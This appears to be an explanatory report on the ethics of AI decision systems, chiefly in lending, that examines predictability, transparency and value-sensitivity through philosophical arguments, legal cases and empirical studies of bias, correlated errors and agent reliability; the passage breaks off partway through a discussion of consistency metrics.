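# Predictability, transparency and value-sensitivity as criteria for the ethics of AI decision systems

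## What do predictability, transparency and value-sensitivity ask of a decision system?

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies now use software to make many decisions that officials, managers or doctors used to make. A decision system is software, usually built with machine learning, that makes or strongly shapes a decision about a person, called the decision subject. The operator is the organisation that uses the system and answers for its decisions. One question in the ethics of AI is what a system must be like before an operator may let it decide. This report examines three answers: people should be able to anticipate the decisions (predictability), somebody should be able to find out how the system reaches them (transparency), and the system should respect what is at stake for those involved (value-sensitivity).

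### A lender that is blind to race

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011) imagine a bank that uses a machine-learning system to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination. The bank replies that discrimination is impossible because the system never receives the applicant's race, which was part of the reason the bank installed it. But the approval rate for black applicants has been falling steadily. When the system is tested on ten real applicants whom a separate panel of human judges rated equally qualified, it accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

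How well the bank can explain this depends on how engineers built the system. With a decision tree, a chain of simple questions that a person can read from top to bottom, an auditor may discover that the software uses the past addresses of applicants who were born or once lived in mostly poor areas. The software doesn't use race directly, but the address acts as a proxy for it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky think it may be nearly impossible to find out why, or even how, a neural network sorts applicants by race.

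In older software, a programmer writes the rules, whereas in machine learning, developers supply examples. For a loan system, these are past loans with a record of who repaid. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its estimates fit those outcomes as well as possible. Nobody chooses which patterns the program learns, so if people from certain districts defaulted more often in the past, it will learn that pattern, and deleting the column for race will not remove it. A neural network is one kind of program that learns this way. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes it as layers of connected units in which training changes the strength of each connection. The result is a very large set of numbers, none of which has a label such as "address".

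Language models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text, and they produce text in reply to instructions. A lender can give one a loan file and ask whether to approve the loan, even though nobody trained the model for lending. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or access to company records, to carry out a task in many steps with little supervision. In lending, an agent might collect and check the documents, decide to refuse the loan, and notify the applicant.

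A weakness of the ten-applicant test is that the applicants only appear to be equal. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) avoids this problem by using invented applicants. In each of its 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications, the two applicants match in income, credit score and the other facts relevant to risk, but one has a name associated with Black Americans and the other a name associated with White Americans. A language model makes the underwriting decision on each application.

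Real lenders have produced cases close to the imagined one. In an *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that Earnest, a student-loan company, had until September 2017 scored applicants for refinancing partly on the average default rate at their college, and that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. The college played the role that the address plays in the imagined case. Earnest denied the allegations and settled. The office's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), records that the company also agreed to drop the variable. Unlike the imagined system, Earnest's model at that time was a scorecard rather than a neural network. People had chosen its variables and weights by hand, so the company's staff could have read it. But the office alleged that the company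 never tested its models for their effect on different groups, so the model's legibility did not help the applicants.

A model that leaves out race can also err in favour of Black borrowers. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited 79,251 personal loans from an American online platform whose model excluded race and gender. They compared profits, reasoning that a lender who prices risk correctly should earn about the same on every group. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers; loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. The researchers traced the gaps partly to risk estimates that were too low for Black borrowers and too high for women. The profit comparison covers only people who got a loan, and the platform had to infer race and gender from names and places of residence. Still,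 the audit is fairly direct evidence that withholding a characteristic from a model does not guarantee how the model will treat the people who have it.

### What software inherits with the job

Bostrom and Yudkowsky concede that most machine design raises no new ethical problems. Making a robot arm that doesn't crush bystanders is a programming challenge, morally no different from making a flame-retardant sofa. But when software takes over mental work with a social side, "the AI algorithm inherits the social requirements", so its failings can be ethical problems as well as engineering defects.

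The argument is roughly that society demands that a loan officer have reasons, apply them consistently from one applicant to the next, and answer for mistakes. These demands belong to the job because they protect the applicant, who needs the protection just as much when software makes the decision. Whoever replaces the officer with software must therefore make sure the software meets them. The argument depends mostly on the claim that the demands belong to the job, which the chapter supports more with an example than with an argument. The example is an applicant whom no bank in the world will accept, while nobody knows why or can find out, even in principle.

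One objection to such demands is that they hold software to a double standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* reports the suggestion by Zerilli and colleagues that people ask machines for explanations of a quality that humans do not always provide. Earnest's history gives the objection some force. According to the Attorney General's Office, the company's human underwriters could override the model until 2018 with no written policy on how to make exceptions, and applicants in similar financial circumstances sometimes got different outcomes. Holding software only to the standard that people actually meet would therefore require little of it.

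But the criteria in the chapter are those that apply to people, meaning what others may demand of them, not how they perform on average. Scale also matters. An applicant turned down by a capricious loan officer can try another bank, but if every bank runs the same model, going elsewhere won't help. That seems a good reason to demand more consistency from software than from any single officer, though it is a weaker reason to demand a kind of explanation that no human could give either.

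Bostrom and Yudkowsky name six of these requirements and call the list a small sample. They explain some at length and others hardly at all.

- Responsibility means that a person answers for the system's failures. The chapter's worry is that software makes an excellent hiding place. An official who overrides the machine takes the blame if the override goes wrong, and so has a career reason to let the machine's decision stand.
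- Transparency means that people can inspect how the system works.
- Auditability goes undefined in the chapter. An audit, in the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, is a formal review of whether a system or organisation complies with the relevant standards. That takes records as well as insight: Earnest must now keep the inputs, the model's prediction and the use its staff made of it for every application.
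- Incorruptibility is resistance to manipulation. The example is a luggage scanner and an object of just the right shape that, next to a pistol, stops the scanner from recognising it.
- Predictability, for Bostrom and Yudkowsky, means predictability "to those they govern", and they defend it by analogy with legal precedent.
- Last comes "a tendency to not make innocent victims scream with helpless frustration". It reads like a joke, but it adds a demand that the other five leave out. An operator could publish its system, keep perfect records and name a responsible manager, and still give a wrongly refused applicant no way to get the refusal undone.

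Some of this list has since become professional doctrine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. Auditability is one of them, adversarial resilience is close to incorruptibility, and legibility is close to transparency. None of the headings corresponds to the two criteria that concern the people subject to a system's decisions, which are that they can predict those decisions and are not left helpless by them.

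### The three criteria

Predictability is how well a given party can anticipate what a system will decide, or whether it will succeed or fail. Bostrom and Yudkowsky mean the first. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) addresses the second, defining predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. The paper distinguishes prediction from explanation, so when a delivery robot loses a parcel, the failure counts as predictable only if someone could have foreseen it, even if people can explain it afterwards. Predictability in this sense also depends on the observer's resources. A series of decisions that looks random to one observer may be easy to forecast for another with more data or computing power.

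Transparency is the extent to which a given party can find out how a system works and why it made a particular decision. *How the machine thinks* distinguishes three sources of opacity, or lack of transparency: deliberate secrecy, the observer's lack of technical skill, and the nature of machine learning at large scale. These sources need different remedies. For example, if a court orders a lender to hand over a neural network, that ends the secrecy but doesn't make the network easier to understand.

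Value-sensitivity is attention to the values at stake. It is not one of the six criteria but comes from a separate strand of work, where the term has two senses. In the first, designers find out what matters to the people a system will affect and build it accordingly, as in Batya Friedman's method of value sensitive design. In the second, the system itself responds to morally relevant facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes much the same distinction between AI systems as tools that people make and use and AI systems as subjects with an ethics of their own. Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss the second sense only for AI with general intelligence, which they say would have to think like an engineer concerned about ethics.

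A lending system is value-sensitive in the first sense if its designer adds a rule that sends an application to a human whenever the arrears began with a hospital stay. A very simple program can apply this rule. A system is value-sensitive in the second sense if, for example, a language model recommends leniency because an applicant wrote that she fell behind while caring for her dying father, although nobody wrote a rule about fathers. Such a system can cover hardships its designers never thought of, so they cannot list in advance what it will respond to.

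### How the criteria come apart

A system can satisfy one of the three and fail another. Take a single lender and change its rule.

Suppose first that the lender draws lots. It publishes the software and the odds, a 70% chance of approval for everyone, and holds the draw in public. There is nothing left to disclose, and no applicant can tell what will happen to her. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the arithmetic for a biased coin with the same odds, using the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the result (1 for approval, 0 for refusal), averaged over many cases. A perfect forecaster scores 0. The best possible forecast here is 0.7 every time, which scores

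0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21.

Someone who knows nothing about the lottery and always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. Complete transparency improves that score by 0.04, the most any disclosure could.

Next, the lender refuses everyone who has missed a payment in the past two years, and keeps the rule secret. A mortgage broker who has sent in several hundred applications will soon be able to predict most of the decisions. He can do this without knowing the rule, perhaps by relying on something that usually accompanies missed payments. The system is predictable to him but opaque. His predictions will be reliable only while the lender keeps the rule, and he will get no warning when it changes.

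Finally, the lender puts the same rule on its website, where everybody can read it. Applicants who know their own payment record can predict the decision before they apply. A nurse who missed two payments while in intensive care gets the same refusal as a man who had the money but chose to spend it on something else. This system is transparent and predictable, but the rule is at fault for ignoring why people missed payments. According to the Attorney General's Office, Earnest had a similarly simple rule until June 2023 that automatically declined applicants who did not have at least a green card, before anyone had considered whether they could repay. The lender with the payment rule could make an exception for hardship, but unless it also defined hardship precisely, some applicants could no longer predict its decision.

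### To whom?

Predictability and transparency are both defined relative to a given party, so a claim about either means little unless it names the party. The lottery, for example, is unpredictable to each applicant, but the lender can forecast its whole portfolio very well. Out of 10,000 applicants, about 7,000 will get a loan, and chance will rarely shift the total by more than a hundred. An auditor needs a forecast for each type of case, while the public has an interest in whether the system will behave next year as it does now.

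Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, measured such a gap in systems that decide consumer complaints. Two language models rewrote real complaints about American financial firms in 36 styles, varying the writer's apparent age, region, education and social status, under instructions to preserve every fact. Three decision systems then chose a remedy. Averaged over many complaints, the rates at which different groups of writers received money differed by at most half a percentage point. But two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money between 2.6% and 6.3% of the time. An operator who watches only the averages would miss the small but real chance that another phrasing would have changed a complainant's outcome, and the complainant cannot tell which phrasing. Not every rewrite preserved the facts, since two outside models flagged material changes in 3.3% and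 11.7% of them, but the instability persisted among rewrites that neither had flagged. All three systems responded at least 49 times as strongly to the facts as to the style.

How transparent a system is also depends on who is examining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the affected person often cannot know how a system reached its output, and that with machine learning even the expert typically cannot. An auditor usually knows more than the affected person but less than the expert. Coots and colleagues had every input the platform used to estimate risk, which no borrower has, but the platform withheld its risk score, so they had to train their own model on the same inputs to check for errors.

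An operator's staff do not always know why its system made a decision. American law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. The Attorney General's Office alleged that employees at Earnest picked these reasons from a drop-down menu that at various times lacked some of the educational variables the models used. When the software failed to generate a reason automatically, an employee had to work out why the model had declined the application without being able to see how the model worked. As a result, some applicants received a wrong reason. An operator in that position can offer little transparency to anyone else.

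The reason for a decision may also lie outside the model, because the model is seldom the whole decision system. Earnest's process had three stages with different models, and fixed "knockout rules" in the first two could end an application before the final risk score. Inspecting the last model would not have explained why those applications ended. What the public can learn also depends on disclosure. The *International AI Safety Report* distinguishes interpretability, how far humans can understand a model's inner workings, from institutional transparency, how much an organisation discloses. A company can have one without the other, for example by publishing a great deal about a model that nobody understands.

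Value-sensitivity requires deciding whose values count. Coots and colleagues found that the platform could correct its risk estimates by adding race and gender to the model. Women, whose risk it overestimated, could then expect cheaper loans, and Black borrowers could expect more expensive ones. Fair-lending law forbids this correction because lenders may not base decisions on those characteristics. A woman who pays too much can object that her risk estimate is inaccurate, but the legislature had a reason for not wanting lenders to sort people by race or sex. The platform's designers cannot satisfy both, even if they consult carefully.

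## Why should people be able to predict the decisions that govern them?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky answer with an analogy from law. Under the principle of *stare decisis*, judges follow earlier decisions whenever they can. This predictability matters because people who draw up a contract need to know how a court will enforce it. An engineer may find the principle perverse, since it ties the future to the past while technology keeps improving. But on their view, the legal system's job is to give citizens a predictable setting in which they can "optimize their own lives", not necessarily to optimise society.

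A couple who know what a bank requires for a mortgage can decide whether to save for another year, pay off the car first or look for a cheaper house. They may do better under a slightly crude rule that they know than under a more accurate one whose results nobody can predict. On this argument, the bank should accept some loss of accuracy so that applicants can plan. But the bank bears that loss while its applicants get most of the benefit, so it has little reason to do this voluntarily.

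In their chapter, Bostrom and Yudkowsky praise decision trees and Bayesian networks (diagrams of how some facts make others more or less probable) because a programmer can inspect them. They discuss predictability a few paragraphs later as a separate requirement, without mentioning any type of model, though summaries often say they prefer trees to neural networks for both reasons. They were right to separate the two. A neural network that nobody retrains can treat identical applications identically, just as a tree does. Trees are also known for changing shape when a few training examples change, so a lender that retrains its tree every month may surprise applicants more than one that leaves a neural network unchanged.

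Elsewhere in the chapter they describe a limit to what anyone can predict. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, made moves that its own programmers could not foresee. If the programmers had been able to work out its moves in advance, it would have played no better than they did. But they could predict that its moves would tend to lead to a win. That assurance is of little use to a loan applicant, who needs to know the decision in her own case. A lender with a very sophisticated model can still let her find out, for example by letting people run their own figures through it before they apply.

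### Rules announced beforehand

In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek defined the rule of law as a condition in which fixed rules, announced beforehand, bind the government in everything it does. People can then foresee fairly well how officials will use their coercive power, and plan accordingly. Hayek compared such rules to signposts, which help travellers wherever they are going, and contrasted them with orders about which road to take. The content of some rules hardly matters as long as everyone knows them, such as whether traffic keeps to the left or the right.

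The legal philosopher Lon Fuller worked out in more detail what this requires. *The Morality of Law* (1964) tells of a king named Rex who tries to reform his country's law and fails in eight different ways. For example, he keeps his code secret at one stage and at another amends it so often that nobody can keep up. Fuller derives eight requirements from these failures. Rules must be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent with one another, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials must apply them as announced.

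Hayek valued predictability mostly because it lets people plan, so by his reasoning a refused applicant who would have done nothing differently has lost little. Fuller, by contrast, thought that a government that rules by announced standards treats people as responsible agents, who can understand a rule and answer for their own conduct. In return for their obedience, it undertakes to judge them by those standards. If it judges them by others, it insults them even when it hasn't disrupted their plans.

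A lender with a secret model that it retrains every month resembles Rex in at least two respects. If the model also relies on applicants' birthplaces, it fails a third requirement, because applicants can't change where they were born. Software can also break the requirement that officials apply the rules as announced, while everyone believes it is following them. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, describes how programmers who turn a written policy into code make mistakes, or make policy themselves by settling its ambiguities. Its example of faulty software is the British Post Office system that led to hundreds of postmasters being convicted of theft or fraud over about twenty years.

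However, both Hayek and Fuller were writing about governments. Hayek thought that a market works only because it disappoints some people's expectations, and a baker has no right to know in advance that his customers will come back. Their arguments therefore apply directly to an agency that uses software to award benefits, but applying them to a bank requires a further premise. The textbook chapter supplies the premise that the more power a firm has over individuals, the more it needs them to regard that power as legitimate. The chapter also rejects the comparison between a model and a single human mind. Bureaucracies with formal procedures have long made most decisions about credit and jobs, partly to curb the whims of individual officials, so software that takes over these decisions faces the same demands that people make of a bureaucracy.

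### Where a model differs from a court

A precedent comes with published reasons, so a lawyer can judge whether they cover her client's situation and argue that the facts differ. A lender's past decisions are confidential, and even if someone leaked them, they would show only the outcomes without the reasons.

A court that overrules a precedent normally says so and explains why, so everyone can adjust. Suppose, by contrast, that in March a lender's model approves most people whose debts take up less than 35% of their income. In April the lender retrains it on data that include a bad winter, and the limit drops to about 30%. The lender now refuses a couple who spent a year getting down to 33%. Nobody at the lender decided to change the limit, and perhaps nobody noticed. An operator that rents a language model from another company has even less control, because the supplier may replace the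 model on its own schedule.

However, the analogy makes courts seem more predictable than they are. A new precedent applies to the parties whose dispute produced it, even though they could not have known it in advance. Disputes that reach judgment also tend to be those in which competent lawyers disagreed about the outcome. A fixed model's decisions don't vary with a judge's mood or with which judge is on duty, but this consistency may not help a complainant who cannot know, as in Priest's experiment, which wording of the same facts would succeed.

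An operator could adopt some of the courts' practices without making its model easier to understand. It could number its versions, announce changes some months ahead, decide pending applications under the old version and publish worked examples. But a lender that has promised notice of changes must leave known errors uncorrected until the notice period ends.

A judge's freedom to see that a case falls outside the purpose of a rule is harder to reproduce in an AI decision system. The textbook chapter describes an American system for deciding how much home care a sick person would get. One field on the form asked about foot problems, and an assessor entered "none" for one person because that person was an amputee. The rule's result was perfectly predictable from that entry, but it defeated the rule's purpose. A judge bound by precedent could have treated the case as different, but the form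 had no place to record the amputation.

### Norms that have to change

Writers on machine ethics often contrast Christopher Santos-Lang, a designer of computer systems for government and industry, with Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They credit him with defending neural networks and genetic algorithms (programs that vary candidate solutions at random and keep the best) because the norms of any age must be free to change, and because people's imperfect obedience to norms has made people less vulnerable than machines to criminal hackers.

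Santos-Lang wrote his paper nine years before their chapter, so he wasn't replying to them. *Ethics for Artificial Intelligences* (2011), his note on republishing the paper, dates the original to 2002. In the note he reports that readers' comments had changed his mind on one point, persuading him that pessimism about the morals of machines that learn is no better founded than pessimism about the morals of our own children. On his website he now says the constructive part of the early paper was misunderstood and is better expressed in later work.

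The later work *Our Responsibility to Manage Evaluative Diversity* (Santos-Lang, 2014) clearly supports the argument about changing norms. Santos-Lang lists "Inherited norms are likely imperfect" among six teachings that he finds in religious texts from several cultures. He also sorts machines by how they evaluate options. An "institutional" machine, such as a calculator, applies fixed rules and produces exact, predictable output. A "gadfly" machine generates novelty, usually from a source of randomness, and never becomes predictable. A "negotiator" learns by switching to whatever has worked best so far.

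His example of a negotiator is a program that trades for profit. One component applies the current trading rules to prices and holdings, and always produces the same output for the same input. Another alters the rules at random. The program tests the altered rules against the old ones in simulated trading, discards whichever set earned less, and starts again. Santos-Lang points out that the rules would stop improving if the component that alters them became predictable, and could get worse if the component that applies them became random.

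That example seems to answer much of the objection people attribute to him. Change requires an unpredictable search for better rules, but the rules in force at any moment can be entirely predictable, as they are in a legal system whose legislature is free to argue about anything. People need notice of changes in order to plan, and a lender could run the random search for months before it announced a new rule. A model can also learn without changing any norm. If a lender trains a neural network on its past approvals, the network will reproduce the norms behind them.

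The closest the 2014 article comes to the argument about hackers is a comparison with blood types. A population with several blood types will survive more kinds of plague, and Santos-Lang suggests that a society with several ways of evaluating options may likewise cope with more kinds of problem. *Moral ecology approaches to machine ethics* (2015) therefore recommends building diverse teams of machines instead of mass-producing one. In its example, a nurse can specialise in personal care because colleagues specialise in standardisation and in profitability. Santos-Lang's evidence that diversity helps societies cope is rather weak. He observes that every society that has survived into modern times was diverse in this sense, but if all societies are diverse, the failed ones were too, so comparing them with the survivors cannot show that diversity helped.

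It is still reasonable to worry about exploitation. Anyone who learns how to fool one copy of a program can fool every copy, and if honest applicants can predict a rule, dishonest ones can too. But neural networks are a poor remedy. They are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs with tiny alterations that cause very different classifications, so an attacker can exploit the same irregularities that make the networks hard for their owners to predict. And a bank clerk who stops a fraud by departing from procedure usually does so because she noticed something odd, not because she is acting at random. Tax authorities use a better method, which is to publish the rules and choose some returns to audit at random.

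### When does an arbitrary refusal wrong someone?

The argument so far assumes that people have some claim to predictable treatment. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, doubt that people have a general claim to it, at least against private lenders and employers. They examine what the common complaint that a decision was arbitrary could mean.

Calling a decision arbitrary could mean that it was unpredictable. Creel and Hellman grant that people have an interest in being able to plan, but think this becomes a right only in special circumstances, for instance when people have applied for a job because of the qualifications the employer advertised. Even then they are unsure. If an employer interviews three candidates with the advertised qualifications, then realises that she misunderstood the job and hires somebody quite different, they do not think that she has wronged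 the three.

It could also mean that no rule governed the decision. Software seldom has that fault, since it runs on rules, though the rules may be too complex to understand. And it could mean that the decision was unreasonable. A lender that refuses people for the sake of profit has a reason, so an applicant would have to complain that its method serves its own aims badly. One mistaken refusal doesn't show this, because every method makes mistakes. She would have to show that good evidence already pointed to a better method. Creel and Hellman argue that this would be a strange complaint, because it implies that the lender owes her a duty to pursue its own interests efficiently.

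They allow for exceptions. Refusing someone a job because of her race wrongs her, but the wrong is the discrimination, which can even serve an employer's aims. In criminal justice, too, people have other rights that make arbitrariness matter.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* disagrees with Creel and Hellman. It argues that people are right not to tolerate an employer that picks staff by tossing a coin or by the colour of their trainers. When the stakes are high enough, respect for those affected requires a decision-maker to be able to justify its method, whether or not they can try elsewhere. This is close to Fuller's view. Creel and Hellman seem to me to have the stronger argument on their own narrow definition, because an efficiently profitable rule may show no more respect for an applicant than a wasteful one. But the disagreement is partly about the definition. If a "good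 reason" must take the applicant's interests seriously, then deciding without one wrongs her, and Creel and Hellman would agree that something is wrong but call it by another name.

### The same people refused everywhere

Creel and Hellman argue that the moral situation changes when many operators make the same mistake. One employer with an odd prejudice against a college does little harm to the college's graduates, who can apply elsewhere unless every employer's software shares the prejudice. Excluding people from a whole area of life needs justification, even when the software serves its users' aims well. Arbitrariness matters indirectly, because a method that doesn't even serve the operator has no benefit to weigh against the harm.

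Such prejudices can arise by accident. Suppose the few people in the training data who attended Williams College all happened to default. A model may learn to refuse everyone from Williams because of this coincidence. Programmers call this overfitting, which means learning peculiarities of the training examples that do not hold elsewhere. In one real case, a system that seemed to diagnose pneumonia from lung scans had learned to recognise the word PORTABLE, which a portable scanner stamped on its images. Patients scanned that way were more likely to have pneumonia.

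Organizations often share the same decision system. Creel and Hellman cite a report that over a third of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies, used the same automated screener for job candidates. Breaking up the supplier of a shared system would help, but competing suppliers may train on the same data. Medical models trained on patients in the United States, for example, have drawn disproportionately on patients from California, Massachusetts and New York.

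The effect of sharing models or data depends on how often the systems fail the same people. If five lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of sound applicants and their errors are independent, all five will refuse one sound applicant in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If they all use the same model, all five will refuse one in ten. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this overlap by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if errors were independent. If all five lenders refused one sound applicant in a hundred, the ratio would be 1,000. In the paper's experiments, systems that shared training data reliably had more overlap in the people they failed.

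In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Toups, Bommasani and colleagues tested commercial systems on eleven datasets of text, images and speech. They consistently found that some people got a wrong result from every available system. When a system improved, it mostly helped people whom a competitor already classified correctly, so improvements rarely reduced the number of people whom every system got wrong.

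Language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so two models picking wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

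These figures suggest that an applicant whom one model misjudges cannot count on an independent second opinion from the next. They do not measure how often real lenders refuse applicants, and some of the overlap occurs because certain cases are hard for any person or model to judge.

### Drawing lots between good models

Creel and Hellman's remedy is to make outcomes less uniform on purpose. Several models can be equally accurate overall and still classify individuals differently. Suppose ten of 1,000 applicants are qualified. One model picks out nine of the ten but misses Juan, and another picks out nine but misses Alice. Each classifies 999 people correctly, so an employer has no reason to prefer either. Following a proposal by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, Creel and Hellman suggest keeping both models and choosing between them at random for each decision.

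If ten employers all use the first model, Juan gets ten refusals. If each employer randomly picks one of the two models, separately from the others, his chance of ten refusals is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Each employer still misses one qualified person, so the scheme doesn't reduce employers' accuracy. The draws have to be separate because if a supplier drew once for Juan and sent the result to every employer, he could still get ten refusals from that one draw. Creel and Hellman add that a single best model implies more precision than hiring warrants, since people can be good employees in many ways and the data capture only some of them.

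The scheme makes decisions less predictable. Under the first model, Alice could count on making every shortlist. Now each decision about her or Juan is a coin toss, and an applicant with exactly the same record as Alice may succeed on the day that she fails. The scheme also encourages people to keep reapplying to one employer until they are selected, unless the employer lets a result stand for some time.

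The conflict is narrower than it seems, though. The other eight qualified applicants satisfy both models, so the draw makes no difference to them. Juan can no longer predict any single decision, but he can predict that at least one of ten employers will almost certainly shortlist him, and that prediction may be more useful to him in planning his life.

Randomising works only where people have many employers or lenders to try. A claimant whom a benefits agency refuses by lot can't take her claim to another agency. Such an agency is also the kind of authority that Hayek and Fuller had in mind. The case for fixed, announced rules is therefore strongest where one body decides alone, while randomising is easier to justify in crowded private markets.

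Randomising also does not help a person whom every model in the draw rejects. Toups and colleagues found such people even among the customers of competing companies, and models trained on one operator's data are likely to share even more errors. Helping these people would require a model trained on different data, or a human reviewer who looks at evidence the models never receive.

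## How is predictability measured, and how predictable are current AI systems?

A success rate, the figure people usually quote, is a poor guide to how predictable an AI system is. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving cars, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. How well the first car drives depends only on how winding the road is, so a passenger with a map can tell whether to get in. The second car's performance depends only on fog, and the performance of two more depends on both. The last two cars' failures follow no pattern that a passenger could easily work out from the road and the weather.

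### The definition, step by step

The paper's definition starts with validity, a number that measures how good an outcome was. For a loan decision, validity could be 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong, or it could measure speed, fairness or safety. When outcomes are scored only as right or wrong, the average validity is the success rate.

A second system, the predictor, takes the facts of a case, and possibly information about the user and the AI system, and returns the probability that the outcome will be valid. For example, when the lender's model estimates whether an applicant will repay, the predictor estimates how likely the model is to be right about that applicant.

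Because predictability depends on the observer's resources, the definition fixes a budget, *b*, which limits data, memory, time, computing power and the like. *F_b* stands for all the predictors that fit within the budget. The unpredictability of the system, *Q*, is the average penalty that the best of them incurs:

Q = min over p̂ in F_b of E[S(p̂, v)]

Here p̂ is the forecast, v is the outcome, E is the average over cases, and S is a scoring rule. The rule must be "proper", meaning that a forecaster's expected penalty is lowest when they state the true probability. The Brier score, (p̂ − v)², is proper.

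Suppose two lenders' systems each make the right decision for 80% of applicants. The first is wrong about exactly the self-employed, who are a fifth of all applicants. The second is wrong about one applicant in five at random. Someone who knows each applicant's employment status can forecast 0 for the self-employed and 1 for everybody else. For the first system these forecasts are always correct, so Q is 0. For the second system employment status is useless, and the best forecast is 0.8 every time, which scores

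0.8 × (0.8 − 1)² + 0.2 × (0.8 − 0)² = 0.032 + 0.128 = 0.16.

A predictor who doesn't know employment status scores 0.16 on both systems. The penalty on the first system is due to ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) and disappears once the predictor learns employment status, while the penalty on the second is due to chance (aleatoric uncertainty), which no information can reduce. An operator that has only the score can't tell which kind of system it owns, and has to keep testing predictors that know other facts.

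The final step is to decide where to use the system. The validity envelope is the largest set of cases in which average validity is at least some level ω and the predictor's average penalty is at most some level σ. If a bank sets ω at 0.95 and σ at 0.05, the first system's envelope contains everyone who isn't self-employed, and the bank can send self-employed applicants to a loan officer. The second system has no envelope, because any group the bank could pick out in advance would contain about the same share of errors.

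A system that is always wrong scores 0 for unpredictability, so a low score is not a merit by itself. For this reason, *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (Doyle, Tucci and colleagues, 2022), a glossary based on a survey of experts, separates predictability from reliability. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends weighing Q against average validity, and argues that the more predictable of two otherwise equal systems is better.

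That advice seems right only if the operator acts on the prediction. The first lender's system makes all its errors on self-employed applicants, who would do better with the second lender, where they have an 80% chance of a correct decision. A bank that knows its software misjudges the self-employed but still lets it decide their applications treats them worse than a bank whose errors are random.

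### An applicant's budget

A decision subject also predicts the system's decisions, but with a very small budget. She has her own case and perhaps a friend's, no file of past decisions, and often only one attempt. A lender with the same facts and 100,000 old applications can make every forecast she can, and many more. Q is the penalty of the best predictor within the budget, so shrinking the budget can raise Q but never lower it. The system is therefore normally at least as unpredictable to applicants as the operator measures it to be. The exception is when an applicant knows something relevant that the lender's predictor never receives, such as that she is about to lose her job.

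She also wants to predict the decision, whereas Q concerns whether the decision is correct. Applicants can perfectly predict the decisions of a lender that refuses everyone, but nobody can tell which refusals were mistakes without knowing who would have repaid, which is what the lender's software is meant to predict. The same formula can measure how predictable the decisions are if v stands for the decision instead of its validity. A published figure for "predictability" could refer to either the decisions or their correctness, so an operator should say which.

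Predictions of an AI system's success can come from people, from the system itself, or from a separate model that an operator trains on the system's past results. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of work by Burnell and colleagues on a competition in which AI agents had to reach rewards in a virtual arena. Forecasting the same overall success rate for every attempt gave a Brier score of 0.248, and using each agent's own success rate improved it to 0.176. A predictor given the agent's identity and the reward's size, distance and position reached 0.154. Adding every other recorded fact about the task improved the score only to 0.148.

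Zhou and colleagues trained a small model to predict when versions of GPT-3, an early language model, would fail at reformatting data. By refusing cases with less than a 1% predicted chance of success, they avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. Zhou and colleagues later found that human ratings of a question's difficulty predict quite well whether a language model will get it wrong, but that people make poor use of difficulty when they look for errors in the model's answers.

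### Fifteen models, five attempts at each task

The most detailed measurements of current AI agents are in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions in the study, which require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, where the agent talks to a customer, changes bookings and pays refunds under written policies. The study used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24.

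Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. After each task they asked the model how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. They computed twelve metrics from the results.

- Four metrics concern consistency, or whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order and cost about the same.
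- Three concern robustness, which is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when tools fail, formats change or somebody rewords the request.
- Predictability has three metrics, all based on the model's stated confidence: calibration, discrimination and the Brier score.
- The two safety metrics are how often the agent obeys its rules, and how serious the violations are when it doesn't.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It excludes safety because an average would hide rare but catastrophic failures.

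Outcome consistency is the metric that matters most to a decision subject. If p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a task, the task scores

(2p̂ − 1)²

and the model's score is the average over tasks. Five successes or five failures give 1. Four successes out of five give (1.6 − 1)² = 0.36, and three give 0.04. The preprint used a formula that gave 0 to every task with mixed results. Readers noticed the mistake, as the researchers explain on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, so consistency scores quoted from the preprint are too low.

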